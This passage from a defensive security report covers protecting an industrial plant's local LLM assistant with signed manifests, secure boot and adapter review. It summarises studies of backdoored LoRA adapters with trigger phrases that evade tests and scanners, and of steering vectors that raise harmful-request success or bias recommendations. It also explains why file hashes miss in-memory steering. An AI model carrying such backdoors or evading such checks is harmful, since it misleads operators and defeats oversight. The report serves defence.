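1. Check the manifest's signature with the plant's public key.
2. Check that the manifest's version number is not too old.
3. Hash every listed file and compare the results with the manifest.
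4. Look for files in the model's folder that the manifest does not list.
5. Start the runtime only if every check passes.

The cost is small. If a PC can read and hash 500 MB a second, the 2 GB of weights take

2,000 MB ÷ 500 MB/s = 4 seconds

and the adapter adds a tenth of a second. On a board with slow storage that manages 100 MB a second, the weights would take 20 seconds. Much of this time is not extra, because the runtime has to read the weights anyway. The best arrangement is to read each file into memory once, hash that copy and use the same copy to run the model. If the loader instead hashes the file on disk and the runtime reads it again later, someone could change the file in between.

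The checking software can be wrong too. Sigstore's *Releases*, the change log for the OMS signing tool, describes a bug in version 1.0. When verification failed, the command-line tool also printed that it had passed and returned the code for success. A start-up script that relied on that code would have loaded an altered model. The developers fixed the bug in version 1.0.1. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files that are in the model's folder but not in the manifest. A plant should leave this option off, because a runtime might load one of those files.

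Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool's package page, still listed its development status as "Alpha" in October 2025. An engineer should therefore test the check by changing one byte in a spare copy of the adapter and confirming that the PC refuses to load it. The test should also cover a missing file, an extra file and a manifest signed with the wrong key, and the engineer should repeat it after each update of the tool.

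The plant also has to decide in advance what happens when a check fails. In this plant, the PC can refuse to load the model, because technicians can go back to the manuals. If the plant wants the assistant to keep working, each PC can hold a second approved copy of the model and check it the same way. Running the base model without its adapter would make the answers worse without changing how the screen looks, so if the plant permits this, the screen should display a prominent notice.

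Most failed checks will probably have ordinary causes, such as a failing disk, an interrupted update or a manual that someone replaced without signing a new manifest. If checks fail every week, staff will look for a way to switch them off. Giving the manuals their own manifest, which the document office can sign, would remove the most frequent cause. The log should record which entry failed, since a changed manual and a changed runtime need different responses. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says failed integrity checks should trigger immediate action, and it advises that devices with poor connections store their records and forward them later.

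These checks run only when the model loads, so a PC that restarts twice a year is checked only twice a year. Repeating them on a schedule would catch changes to the files between restarts, but detecting changes to the model in memory requires other methods.

### The chain beneath the check

An intruder who can replace the loader can get any model approved. Replacing the plant's public key on the PC is just as effective, because the intruder can then sign a manifest with their own key. So something has to check the loader and the key, something earlier has to check that, and so on back to hardware or firmware that is much harder to change.

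**Secure boot** is the first part of the chain. At start-up, each program checks the signature of the next before running it, from the firmware to the bootloader (which starts the operating system) to the kernel (the operating system's core). *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026* (Richard Hicks, 2025) describes the hierarchy of keys used on a PC. The device maker's platform key authorises a second set of keys, which authorise changes to two lists, one of signers and programs that may run and one of those that may not.

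Many embedded devices that run Windows never had secure boot switched on, according to *Secure Boot Certificates Expire in June 2026*, a blog post by the electronics distributor Arrow. On many small boards, secure boot stays off until the builder permanently writes a key into the chip. An assessor should check on the device itself whether secure boot is on, instead of relying on the data sheet.

Secure boot normally verifies only up to the kernel, so it doesn't cover the loader or the model's files. A read-only system image can extend the protection to them. On Linux, dm-verity divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one. It then hashes the hashes in groups of 128, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. When a program reads a block, the kernel recomputes the hashes on the path up to the root and returns an error if one doesn't match. If secure boot also verifies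 the root hash, every file in the image has the same protection as the kernel.

The loader, the runtime and the plant's public key belong in this image. The base weights could go there too:

- 2,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 4,096 ≈ 488,300 blocks
- 488,300 × 32 bytes per hash ≈ 15.6 MB of hashes, or 0.8% of the file

The kernel would then check the weights whenever the runtime reads them, including when it rereads them later. But changing the model would require building and signing a new system image. The adapter and manuals change more often, so they can reasonably stay outside the image and rely on the manifest.

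A read-only image does not stop an administrator from running a different program with a different model from another folder. The plant also needs the operating system to allow only approved programs to run.

**Measured boot** keeps a record of what started. Before each program runs, the one before it hashes it and sends the hash to the TPM, the chip or firmware component that stores keys. The TPM holds the record in special registers that software cannot set directly. Software can only extend a register, which means that the TPM combines the old value R with the new hash m and stores the result:

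R_new = SHA-256(R_old ‖ m)

The symbol ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. The register starts at zero when the device powers on. After three programs with hashes m₁, m₂ and m₃ it has gone through

- R₁ = SHA-256(0 ‖ m₁)
- R₂ = SHA-256(R₁ ‖ m₂)
- R₃ = SHA-256(R₂ ‖ m₃)

If someone alters the second program, m₂ changes, and so do R₂ and R₃. Nobody knows a practical way to choose later values that return the register to the expected R₃. A loader can also extend a register with the hash of the model's manifest, so that the record includes the model.

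With measured boot alone, a PC that starts an altered program records it in the TPM's registers and carries on. The TPM can also hold the adapter's decryption key and release it only when the registers have the expected values, so an altered PC could not decrypt its adapter. The device can also report the register values to another machine for checking. Legitimate updates change the registers too, so if the plant updates the bootloader without preparing the TPM for the new values, the PC will be unable to decrypt its adapter.

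### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose the plant signs version 7 of its manifest, then finds that the adapter it lists leaves out a safety step. The plant signs version 8 with a corrected adapter. Version 7 still has a valid signature and matching hashes, so if someone reinstalls it, it will pass every check described so far except the version check.

For the version check, the device needs a minimum version that nobody can lower. A TPM can store a counter that only goes up. Once the plant has raised the counter to 8, the loader rejects version 7 even if its signature is valid. Raising the counter therefore also rules out keeping an older version as a fallback. The plant could run version 8 for a few weeks before raising the counter, but if version 7 is dangerous, it should raise the counter immediately and accept having no fallback. To bring back an old adapter later, the plant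 can sign it again under a new version number.

Secure boot on PCs blocks old versions by adding them to a list of programs that may not run. Earlier additions responded to the BlackLotus and BootHole attacks, according to Eclypsium, a firmware security company. Many PCs can no longer receive additions. Microsoft's 2011 certificates, which PCs use to authorise boot software and changes to the lists, expired on 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026, according to Richard Hicks.

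Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC without the 2023 replacement certificates still starts normally and gets ordinary Windows updates, but gets no new fixes for boot software and no new entries on its revocation list. If someone discovers a flaw in a signed bootloader next year, that PC will keep accepting the bootloader.

The notice covers the Windows IoT editions that industrial PCs often run. Most personal PCs get the new certificates automatically, but some devices need a firmware update from their maker, who may provide one only while the device is supported. Several administrators commented on Hicks' article that the certificate update never finished on some of their PCs. Two of them mentioned a password on the firmware settings, which is a common precaution in plants, but nobody established that the password was the cause.

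### Published flaws in boot software

Small boards often start through U-Boot, an open-source bootloader that can verify the signature on a package containing the kernel and its supporting files. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Binarly, a firmware security company, had found six flaws in this verification. All six occur while U-Boot reads the package, before it checks the signature. Two could let an attacker run code, and the other four only crash the device. Most of the vulnerable code has been in U-Boot since 2013, through more than 50 releases, and many device makers have built their own firmware on U-Boot.

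The two flaws that let an attacker run code are much more serious than the crashes, because code that runs so early could interfere with all the later checks, including the measurements. Binarly scores one of the crashes 4.6 out of 10 in its advisory, *Denial of service in U-Boot during FIT image signature verification*, and treats it as requiring physical access. In a plant, someone with physical access could usually stop the device by unplugging it.

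Two other flaws arose because checks did not cover everything they should have, the same mistake as leaving the template out of a manifest. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-46728* (2026) records that U-Boot before version 2026.04 left some information out of a hash, which allowed attackers to bypass the signature check. The flaw has a severity score of 8.2. NVD's *CVE-2026-33243*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that for about ten years an attacker could make barebox, another bootloader, start different files from the ones it had verified.

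In December 2025 CISA issued an advisory for industrial operators on another U-Boot flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-24857* gives the flaw a score of 7.6 and lists physical access as the route of attack. CISA (2026) listed an updated version of the advisory in March. The advisory, *Universal Boot Loader (U-Boot)*, relays the maintainer's advice to upgrade and to keep the device physically secure. A PC beside a machine on a factory floor often isn't physically secure, so its operator has to rely on upgrading.

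Upgrading once is not enough, because version 2026.04 fixed the hash flaw but Binarly lists that version as affected by the crash it described in July. None of these records describes an attack on a plant, and secure boot still stops anyone who lacks a working exploit. But a plant should update the bootloader regularly and, before buying a board, ask how long its maker will supply updates.

### Bills of materials

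When someone reports such a flaw, the plant needs to know which of its devices have the affected version. An engineer can find them with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product, with their versions and suppliers. A model bill of materials extends the SBOM to models, datasets and licences. The plant needs these lists as well as the manifest, because a PC can use the manifest to check that its files are the approved ones, but an approved runtime may later turn out to have a flaw.

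In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 minimum elements, in seven groups, for bills of materials for AI systems. They include the model's hash, the hashing algorithm, the predecessor of a fine-tuned model and the runtime environment. The elements are voluntary, and the group says that a bill of materials is not sufficient by itself and needs to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. They add to the general requirements for software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July. None of the 13 elements for models is specifically a prompt template or a system prompt, so a plant that follows the G7 list should add both.

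Model publishers supply incomplete information about their models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. The part covering datasets, limitations and safety was only 19.5% complete on average. About 73% of the models had a licence on record and 39% had a named dataset.

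These scores come from one automatic tool and measure only whether a field is filled in, not whether its content is true. One category scored 40% for nearly every model, which suggests that the tool could not fill some of the fields. Still, a plant can't expect to download a complete bill of materials with its model. It will have to write down itself where it got the weights, who quantized them and with which program, which records the adapter was trained on, and which runtime and bootloader versions each PC has.

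## Accepting and controlling adapters

In the hypothetical plant, all 40 PCs will load any adapter that the plant has signed, so someone has to check that an adapter is acceptable before the plant signs it. A plant can draw on many other users' experience with a popular base model, but its adapter may have no other users. The adapter is also the easiest part of the assistant to replace.

### How an adapter can change unnoticed

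The plant's adapter is 50 MB and the base weights are 2 GB, so copying or replacing the adapter takes seconds. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running AI models, says a typical adapter is 1–2% of the model's size and warns about adapters that reach production without vetting or signing.

The runtime also finds an adapter by its name or location. According to Debian's manual page for llama.cpp, the start command gives the path to one or more adapter files. If someone puts a different file at one of those paths, the runtime loads it the same way, provided that its dimensions fit the base model. The swap doesn't change the base weights, so their hash stays correct, and a plant that checks only the base weights would find nothing wrong, even if every answer had changed.

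The signed manifest closes this gap by listing the adapter's hash. It also needs its entry for the start command, because llama.cpp lets the operator set a strength for each adapter there, and changing the strength doesn't change the hash. The runtime multiplies the adapter's correction by this number, so a strength of zero switches the adapter off and a very high one could make the answers useless.

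Some runtimes can change adapters without restarting. In vLLM, a runtime used mainly on servers, each request can specify an adapter by name, and KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService* reports that switching takes 1 to 5 milliseconds. The vLLM documentation warns against letting requests load new adapters in production, except in "an isolated, fully trusted environment", which rules out a factory PC that contractors can reach.

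### Backdoors in a controlled study

An adapter can also be harmful from the start. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured how little poisoned training data it takes to backdoor an adapter and how well a buyer could detect the backdoor.

The adapters in the study sorted text into harmless messages and "injections", messages written to take control of a language model. Lelle trained them on 546 clean examples, plus up to 50 poisoned ones that taught the adapter to classify an injection as harmless when a trigger phrase came before it. The test set had 116 new messages, 60 of them injections.

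| Base model | Poisoned examples | As a share of the clean ones | Triggered injections passed as harmless | Accuracy on ordinary messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 0 | 0% | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 10 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 23 | 4.2% | 92% | 95.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 0 | 0% | 0% | 98.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 15 | 2.7% | 96% | 97.4% |
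| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0 | 0% | 1.1% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 25 | 4.6% | 71% | 94.8% |

The larger Qwen model needed less poisoned data than the smaller one. The Llama figure is an average over three adapters, which ranged from under 30% to about 90%.

The last column matters most for acceptance. On the small Qwen model, clean and backdoored adapters did equally well on ordinary messages, so the standard test would have given a buyer no reason to reject the backdoored ones. The backdoored Llama adapters lost about three points (roughly four messages out of 116), which a buyer without a clean counterpart to compare against would probably attribute to normal variation.

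Lelle also tested how closely an input has to match the trigger, a phrase that cited an RFC (one of the numbered documents that define internet standards). With 50 poisoned examples, the small Qwen adapter let through 96% of injections that followed a citation of another RFC, but only 17% when the citation had the same form and named a different standards body. The Llama adapters, trained on the same data, responded to almost anything that began with the letters "per", the first word of the trigger, including a nonsense phrase that started with "perfunctory".

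A second trigger, made of common English words, generalized only to close variants of itself and worked less reliably, at 79% on average. A tester therefore can't cover "citations" or "official-sounding phrases" as a class, because one model may respond to one word in the phrase and another model to a different word.

These results all come from one classification task with one-word answers. The percentages may not carry over to an assistant that writes maintenance advice, but hiding a rule behind a phrase does not depend on the task.

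### How well detectors work

Lelle's detector runs the adapter on known injections with various phrases in front of them. For each phrase it records how often the adapter lets the injection through, and then it computes

gap = highest rate − average rate

This difference was 0.02 (0.02 − 0.00) for a clean adapter and 0.68 (1.00 − 0.32) for one trained with 50 poisoned examples. The average rate alone was a second score.

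Lelle applied both scores to 34 adapters on the small Qwen model, 30 of them poisoned. When the test phrases included any RFC citation, each score caught all 30 without flagging a clean adapter. When none of the phrases related to RFCs, the gap caught 25 and the average caught 26. The missed adapters had weak backdoors.

The second trigger was harder to detect. Without related phrases in the test, the clean adapter had a gap of 0.029, larger than the gaps of two of the three backdoored adapters. The average rate still flagged two of the three, and the third was right at the threshold.

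Other detectors inspect the weights without running the model, which is quick and needs no guesses about triggers. Lelle measured how much the size of an adapter's corrections varies across the model, and this statistic separated all 34 adapters into poisoned and clean without error. But on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, 11 of 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest-scoring clean one, because the random starting point of each training run changed the statistic more than the poisoning did. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

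More elaborate scanners learn from examples of clean and backdoored adapters. A survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reports that one such scanner, PEFTGuard, was nearly perfect on its own benchmark of 13,300 adapters but caught none of those made by a later attack method.

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) examined this weakness in *Z-PEFT* by training each of three scanners on three styles of attack and testing it on a fourth. They measured AUROC, the probability that a scanner ranks a randomly chosen backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1.

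| Scanner | Mean AUROC on unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|
| Z-PEFT | 0.94 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.84 |
| The scanner from *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) | 0.47 |

The comparison somewhat favours Z-PEFT, since its developers ran the test and stopped PEFTGuard's training after 24 hours. Even so, Z-PEFT's score fell to 0.635 on one unfamiliar attack when they trained it on a broader mix of adapters. It scored 0.26 on an unfamiliar type of adapter, meaning it mostly ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than malicious ones. The developers did not test it against an attacker who knows about the scanner.

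A plant can reject an adapter if a scanner raises an alarm. A pass is much weaker evidence that the adapter is safe, because the plant doesn't know whether its case resembles those the scanner was trained on.

### Reviewing an adapter before signing it

Neither ordinary tests nor scanners reliably find backdoors, so an adapter's source matters more than any inspection of the finished file. Public sites let people share adapters without institutional review, according to the same survey. An adapter from a supplier under contract is better, because the plant can ask for the training records and require the adapter to pass an agreed test. An adapter the plant trained itself is better still, because the plant can read all the training data.

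Reading the training data is often practical. The mill assistant's adapter was trained on 686 questions and answers, which one person could read in about 11.5 hours at a minute each. If Lelle's 4.2% applied to that set, about 29 entries would be poisoned. A random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 89% of the time, but the reader would still have to recognise it, so it is better to spend two days reading everything. For a set of 100,000 repair records, the plant would have to rely on samples and on knowing who can write to the records. In the invented plant, that includes every technician and contractor with the shared account.

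A second person, who did not train the adapter, should then check the file itself against the training record. This reviewer needs to know which base model the adapter belongs to, its rank, its strength and which matrices it changes. The file size is a quick test of those answers. At rank 16, the correction to one matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 takes 65,536 numbers. If the adapter changes 196 such matrices and stores each number in 32 bits, the file should hold

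196 × 65,536 × 4 bytes ≈ 51 MB

which agrees with the plant's 50 MB. A 120 MB file would need an explanation. The size reveals the wrong file or the wrong settings, but not a backdoor, because a poisoned adapter is as large as a clean one.

The reviewer's approval should be a condition of signing, and a loader that requires two people's signatures would enforce it.

### Testing on the plant's own questions

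The plant should test an adapter on the same quantized model, runtime and settings that the PCs use. An adapter that passes the test on the full-precision base model can produce different decisions on the quantized one, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*. If the plant later changes the quantization, it has to repeat the test.

Testing on the device uses mostly machine time. The mill assistant takes 20 seconds per query on a Jetson and 77 on a RevPi, so 600 questions would take 3.3 or 12.8 hours. Grading the answers takes more of people's time. Running the previous adapter on the same questions shortens the grading, because graders can start with the answers that differ.

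Before the test, the plant has to write down what counts as a failure. For a maintenance assistant, that might be an answer that names the wrong part, contradicts the manual or leaves out a precaution.

Suppose the new adapter answers all 600 questions without a failure. If its true failure rate on such questions is p, the chance of 600 good answers in a row is (1 − p)^600. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

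p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.005

The plant can therefore say with 95% confidence that the adapter fails on fewer than about 0.5% of similar questions. The same formula works for other numbers of questions:

| Questions without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If technicians at the plant ask 200 questions a day, a failure rate of 0.5% means one bad answer a day on average. A single failure among the 600 tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.8%.

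The limit holds only if the questions are independent and resemble the ones people will ask. Sixty questions, each reworded ten ways, are closer to 60 tests than to 600, and questions used to train the adapter don't count. The limit also covers the mixture as a whole. If only 30 of the 600 questions concern isolating a machine before repair, the limit for those is 9.5%, as in the first row, and failures on those questions could injure someone. It makes sense to use several hundred isolation questions even if technicians rarely ask them.

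The formula also shows how little four clean adapters can establish about Lelle's detector. Four passes without a false alarm would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

or 53%. The real evidence is weaker than that, because Lelle set the thresholds using those same four adapters.

The 600 questions say almost nothing about an unknown trigger. Suppose the trigger phrase would turn up by chance in one ordinary question out of 100,000. The probability that it appears anywhere in the test is

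1 − 0.99999^600 ≈ 0.006

so an adapter with a backdoor that works every time would pass 99.4% of the time. After that, anyone who knows the phrase could type it whenever they liked.

The plant can slightly improve its chance of exposing a hidden trigger by repeating 30 of its questions with each of 20 phrases in front, including machine names, fault codes, supplier names and citations of standards. This adds 600 runs. Lelle's results suggest that a phrase that only shares a word with the trigger will sometimes expose it. However, unrelated phrases mostly failed to expose one of the triggers in those results, so the plant should be just as strict about an adapter's source after a clean result.

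### Switching off dynamic loading

The runtime has to load only the approved adapter. vLLM does not load new adapters on request unless the operator sets an environment variable that allows it, and the plant should leave that variable unset.

A llama.cpp change from August 2024, *server : add lora hotswap endpoint (WIP)*, lets the server load adapters at startup and apply them later in response to a request. Starting the server with only the approved adapter therefore limits what a request can apply. Someone who can send requests might still be able to turn off the approved adapter without the technicians noticing. Only the assistant's program should be able to reach the server, and the plant should block the request that controls adapters. An engineer can test this by sending that request from an ordinary user account and confirming that it fails.

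### Merged or separate

The plant can avoid some of these problems by merging the adapter into the base weights. llama.cpp has a tool for this, *export-lora* (2024).

| | Merged | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Files to check | One model file | Base weights and adapter, plus the strength setting |
| Base weights' hash | Changes with every new adapter | Stays the same |
| Sending an update to 40 PCs | 40 × 2 GB = 80 GB | 40 × 50 MB = 2 GB |
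| Several tasks on one PC | A full model for each task | One base model with several adapters |
| Scanning the adapter's weights | Before merging | At any time |

Update size is a weak objection on most plant networks, but a serious one for a pumping station on a slow radio link. At 10 MB a second, 80 GB takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes, so it can be transferred overnight.

Merging makes it harder to inspect what the PCs are running, because comparing a quantized merged model with the base weights recovers only a rough version of the adapter's correction. The plant should therefore scan and review the adapter before merging it, and keep the original. If the merge tool produces identical files each time, the second reviewer can also repeat the merge on another computer and compare hashes.

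A merged file also rules out one promising kind of detector. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) monitors activations inside the adapter while the model processes a question, and blocks the question if they spike unusually. On 75 backdoored adapters, it rejected 98.49% of the questions that contained a trigger and passed 96.59% of the clean ones. The adapter must be separate because merging mixes its signal with the much larger one from the base model. The paper's evidence that merging weakens detection is indirect, since the rival detectors it compares also differ in other ways.

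At those rates, a plant that handles 200 ordinary questions a day would see about seven refusals, nearly all of them false alarms. The models had 7 to 13 billion weights and ran on data-centre graphics processors, so a plant running a smaller model on a small board would have to measure the detector's accuracy and speed itself.

Merging is the better choice for the invented plant, which has one task and perhaps a few new adapters a year. The loader then has one model file to check. The start command should contain no adapter, and this needs a separate check because llama.cpp can load another adapter on top of a merged model.

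## Detecting steering of a running model

The start command that loads an adapter can also load a steering vector, a list of numbers that the runtime adds to the model's activations while it processes text. For the activations h at one layer, the change is

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. If three of the activations are (0.40, −1.10, 0.25), the matching part of v is (0.10, 0.30, −0.20) and α is 2, the next layer receives (0.60, −0.50, −0.15). With α at zero, the model runs normally. If a layer's vectors are 2,048 numbers long, a steering vector stored at 32 bits takes only 2,048 × 4 = 8,192 bytes.

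Steering has legitimate uses. Without retraining a model, developers can add vectors to make it more truthful, less inclined to flatter, or more likely to produce output in a format that other software can read. However, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which steering often had no effect or did not carry over to new inputs, and one that raises doubt about whether it works better than changing the prompt.

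A plant assistant rarely needs steering. The mill assistant used a grammar instead to get a fixed output format. If a plant bans all steering, any steering vector found on a PC is evidence of tampering or a mistake.

### Simpler ways to change the answers

Editing the system prompt is easier than steering and can do as much harm, so someone who wants to change the assistant's answers may not need to steer the model.

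| Change | Access it usually needs | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Permission to edit the file that holds it | The manifest's hash of the prompt |
| Prompt template | Permission to edit the model file or the start command | The manifest's hash of the template |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Permission to edit the start command | The manifest's hash of the command |
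| Steering through a vector file | Permission to edit the start command and restart the runtime | The hash of the command, but not of the weights |
| Steering through an altered runtime | Permission to replace the program | The hash of the runtime |
| Steering in the memory of a running program | Administrator rights | No file check, though the answers may change |

The best-known public cases involve the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Fortune (2025), an employee told Grok in February 2025 to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so users spotted the instruction and the company removed it. In May, another unauthorised change led Grok to bring up controversial theories about South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue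 Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted someone had bypassed its review process for prompts. A factory's system prompt has no outside readers, and a change that only left out a precaution would attract much less attention.

A hash of the start command also does not cover settings that reach the runtime through environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Debian's llama.cpp documentation shows that many options, including the model file and the template, can be set this way. A value in the start command overrides the environment variable for the same option, so the plant should write every important value into the command, even where the default would do, and start the runtime with no llama.cpp variables set for other options.

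### Measured effects of steering

Li, Fastowski and colleagues audited six open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They steered each model towards traits with no obvious link to safety, such as openness or flattery, then gave it harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Another AI model judged whether each answer was harmful.

Steering a 14-billion-weight Qwen model raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 4% to 42%. The share reached 80% when the requests also included simple attacks, meaning stock wording that discourages a refusal. These increases were unusually large. Across the six models, steering without attacks typically changed the share by less than 15 percentage points, and some vectors lowered it. One of those vectors also made the Qwen models refuse far more harmless requests, which would make the assistant seem unhelpful to technicians.

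A vector's effect depended largely on how much it overlapped with an activation direction associated with refusing. For five of the six models, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in effect between vectors in one of the attack settings. But removing the overlapping part reduced the average effect by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The overlap is therefore much more useful for predicting which vectors are risky than for repairing them.

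Well-intentioned steering can have similar effects. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, as a developer might to make them more useful. They steered the models either to refuse fewer harmless requests or to produce JSON, a structured text format that software can read. Both kinds of steering worked. Gemma-7B, for example, refused 1% of harmless requests after steering, down from 18%.

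Xiong and colleagues then tried 400 harmful requests. Steering for helpfulness raised the success rate on Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%, and steering for JSON raised it on Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%. They recommend testing a model with and without steering before release, and again whenever the vector or its strength changes.

All these figures measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A maintenance assistant rarely gets such requests, and a refusal test would not detect wrong torque values. Xiong and colleagues consider it plausible that steering also harms truthfulness, but they did not test this.

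The closest evidence that steering can change factual answers comes from *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025), which steered five models towards a chosen wrong answer on 150 general-knowledge questions. Averaged over several steering strengths, the unmodified models gave that answer in 14% to 33% of trials. At the highest strength, 55% of one model's answers were incoherent, which a technician would notice. Steering might similarly lead an assistant to name the wrong part or skip a step, but none of these studies tested maintenance or process advice.

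### Steering vectors from suppliers

Plant staff could also install a harmful vector themselves, believing it useful. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight open-source libraries and sharing platforms for steering, including llama.cpp's control vectors feature. They found no signatures or hash checks on the vectors, no limit on which activations an add-on could read or change, and no monitoring while the model ran.

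They also built a malicious add-on presented as a safety feature. On five models, it steered product recommendations towards chosen brands in up to 97.8% of cases while still performing its advertised safety function. Their own runtime defence cut this success rate by 80% in the set-up they tested. Brand recommendations are a little more relevant to a plant than refusals, since an assistant might recommend spare parts.

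Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, tampered with the example texts from which a steering vector is calculated. On two open models, 20% to 55% of harmful requests succeeded with the resulting vectors. With vectors from the untouched texts, fewer than 11% succeeded in seven of eight combinations of model and purpose. The advertised function, such as answering in Spanish, mostly worked as well as before. A certificate that the vector had been calculated correctly from the published texts did not help, because the texts themselves had been tampered with.

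Removing the part of the vector that overlapped with the refusal direction recovered about 82% of the difference, far more than the 11% to 25% in the audit by Li, Fastowski and colleagues. This is probably because the tampering had concentrated the harm in that direction. The same repair may not work on a vector that alters technical answers.

A plant that wants to use a steering vector should put it through the same review as an adapter. Suppliers may also use steering in finished products, so purchasing engineers should ask about it.

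### Why file hashes miss steering

Steering does not change the weights, so the model file's hash stays correct no matter how much the answers change. A check of the manifest's other entries at the next start will still detect a vector file added to the start command or a modified runtime.

File checks can't reveal a change that someone later makes in memory, however often the plant repeats them. The manifest also doesn't protect against a bad vector that the plant has signed. To detect these cases, the plant has to examine what the model does. To prevent them, it has to limit who can reach the running program, and some plants do this with hardware that isolates the program from the operating system.

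### Fewer administrators and a fixed configuration

Altering a running program normally takes administrator rights, so the number of people who have them on the PCs matters more than any change the plant can make to the model. An assessor should ask for a list of every administrator account, including those of remote-support firms and groups managed from the office network, and why each one exists. Technicians who only ask the model questions don't need these rights. The plant can give outside contractors accounts that expire when the job ends.

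The runtime should use an account without administrator rights. Otherwise, someone who exploits a flaw in the runtime could control the whole PC.

Some of the llama.cpp server's defaults are safe and should be kept. According to Debian's documentation, the server accepts connections only from its own PC and rejects requests to change its global properties, unless the operator changes these settings. By default, however, it requires no API key (a password for programs), so any other program on the PC can send it requests. The plant should set a key and store it where only the assistant's program can read it.

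The approved start command belongs in the read-only system image, with no steering option in it. Debian's *llama-server* manual page lists three control-vector options that an engineer can look for. The running process is also worth checking, because someone could have started the runtime by hand with a different command. Operating systems can show its command and environment, and a scheduled job could compare both with the approved values.

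Adding a vector through the start command also requires restarting the runtime. On a PC that normally restarts twice a year, an extra restart is easy to spot if the PC sends its logs to another machine, where the PC's administrator can't edit them. The plant can then check each restart against its maintenance records.

### Fixed test questions

To detect changes that get past these measures, the plant can compare the assistant's answers with a reference. An engineer runs a set of questions on a known-good PC, with the temperature at zero, and saves the answers. Each night, every PC answers the same questions. A separate computer should compare the results with the saved ones, since anyone able to steer the model on a PC could also change the result of a comparison run there.

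The arithmetic is the same as for testing an adapter. If steering alters a share q of all answers, the chance that n questions show at least one change is

1 − (1 − q)^n

For q = 5% and n = 60, this gives 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954, or about 95%.

| Share of answers that steering alters | Chance that 60 questions show a change |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 26% |

At the speeds measured for the mill assistant, 60 questions take 20 minutes on a Jetson and 77 minutes on a RevPi. It is better to write 600 questions and ask a different 60 each night, because repeating the same 60 does not improve the odds of detection. If steering did not change the answers to those questions on Monday, it will not change them on Tuesday. After ten nights, the plant has a 95% chance of catching steering that alters only 0.5% of answers.

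The saved answers should include their manifest's version number. The engineer has to produce new answers after every approved update to the model, prompt or runtime.

Steering can also shift the model's probabilities without changing the words it finally picks, so comparing probabilities should reveal smaller changes than comparing text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a test of this kind for cloud models. They send the single letter "x" and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest first tokens of the reply. They do this ten times at the start and ten times later, average the value for each token, and calculate

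S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

where a_i and b_i are the earlier and later averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. To judge whether S is too large to be chance, they shuffle the twenty measurements into two random groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ as much.

The test had an AUROC of 0.915 on 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, compared with 0.878 for a quiz of 100 algebra questions that used thousands of times as many tokens. The alterations included further training, deleted weights and random noise. In some cases the test detected a single step of further training. Adapters were the hardest change to detect for every method compared.

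Steering was not among the alterations. A vector that the runtime adds on every input would probably shift the probabilities after "x" too, while one that acts only on certain topics might not. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also uses the first token and finds that combining several prompts improves detection. A plant could therefore record first-token probabilities as well as answers for all 60 of its questions, with almost no extra computation.

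### False alarms from numerical differences

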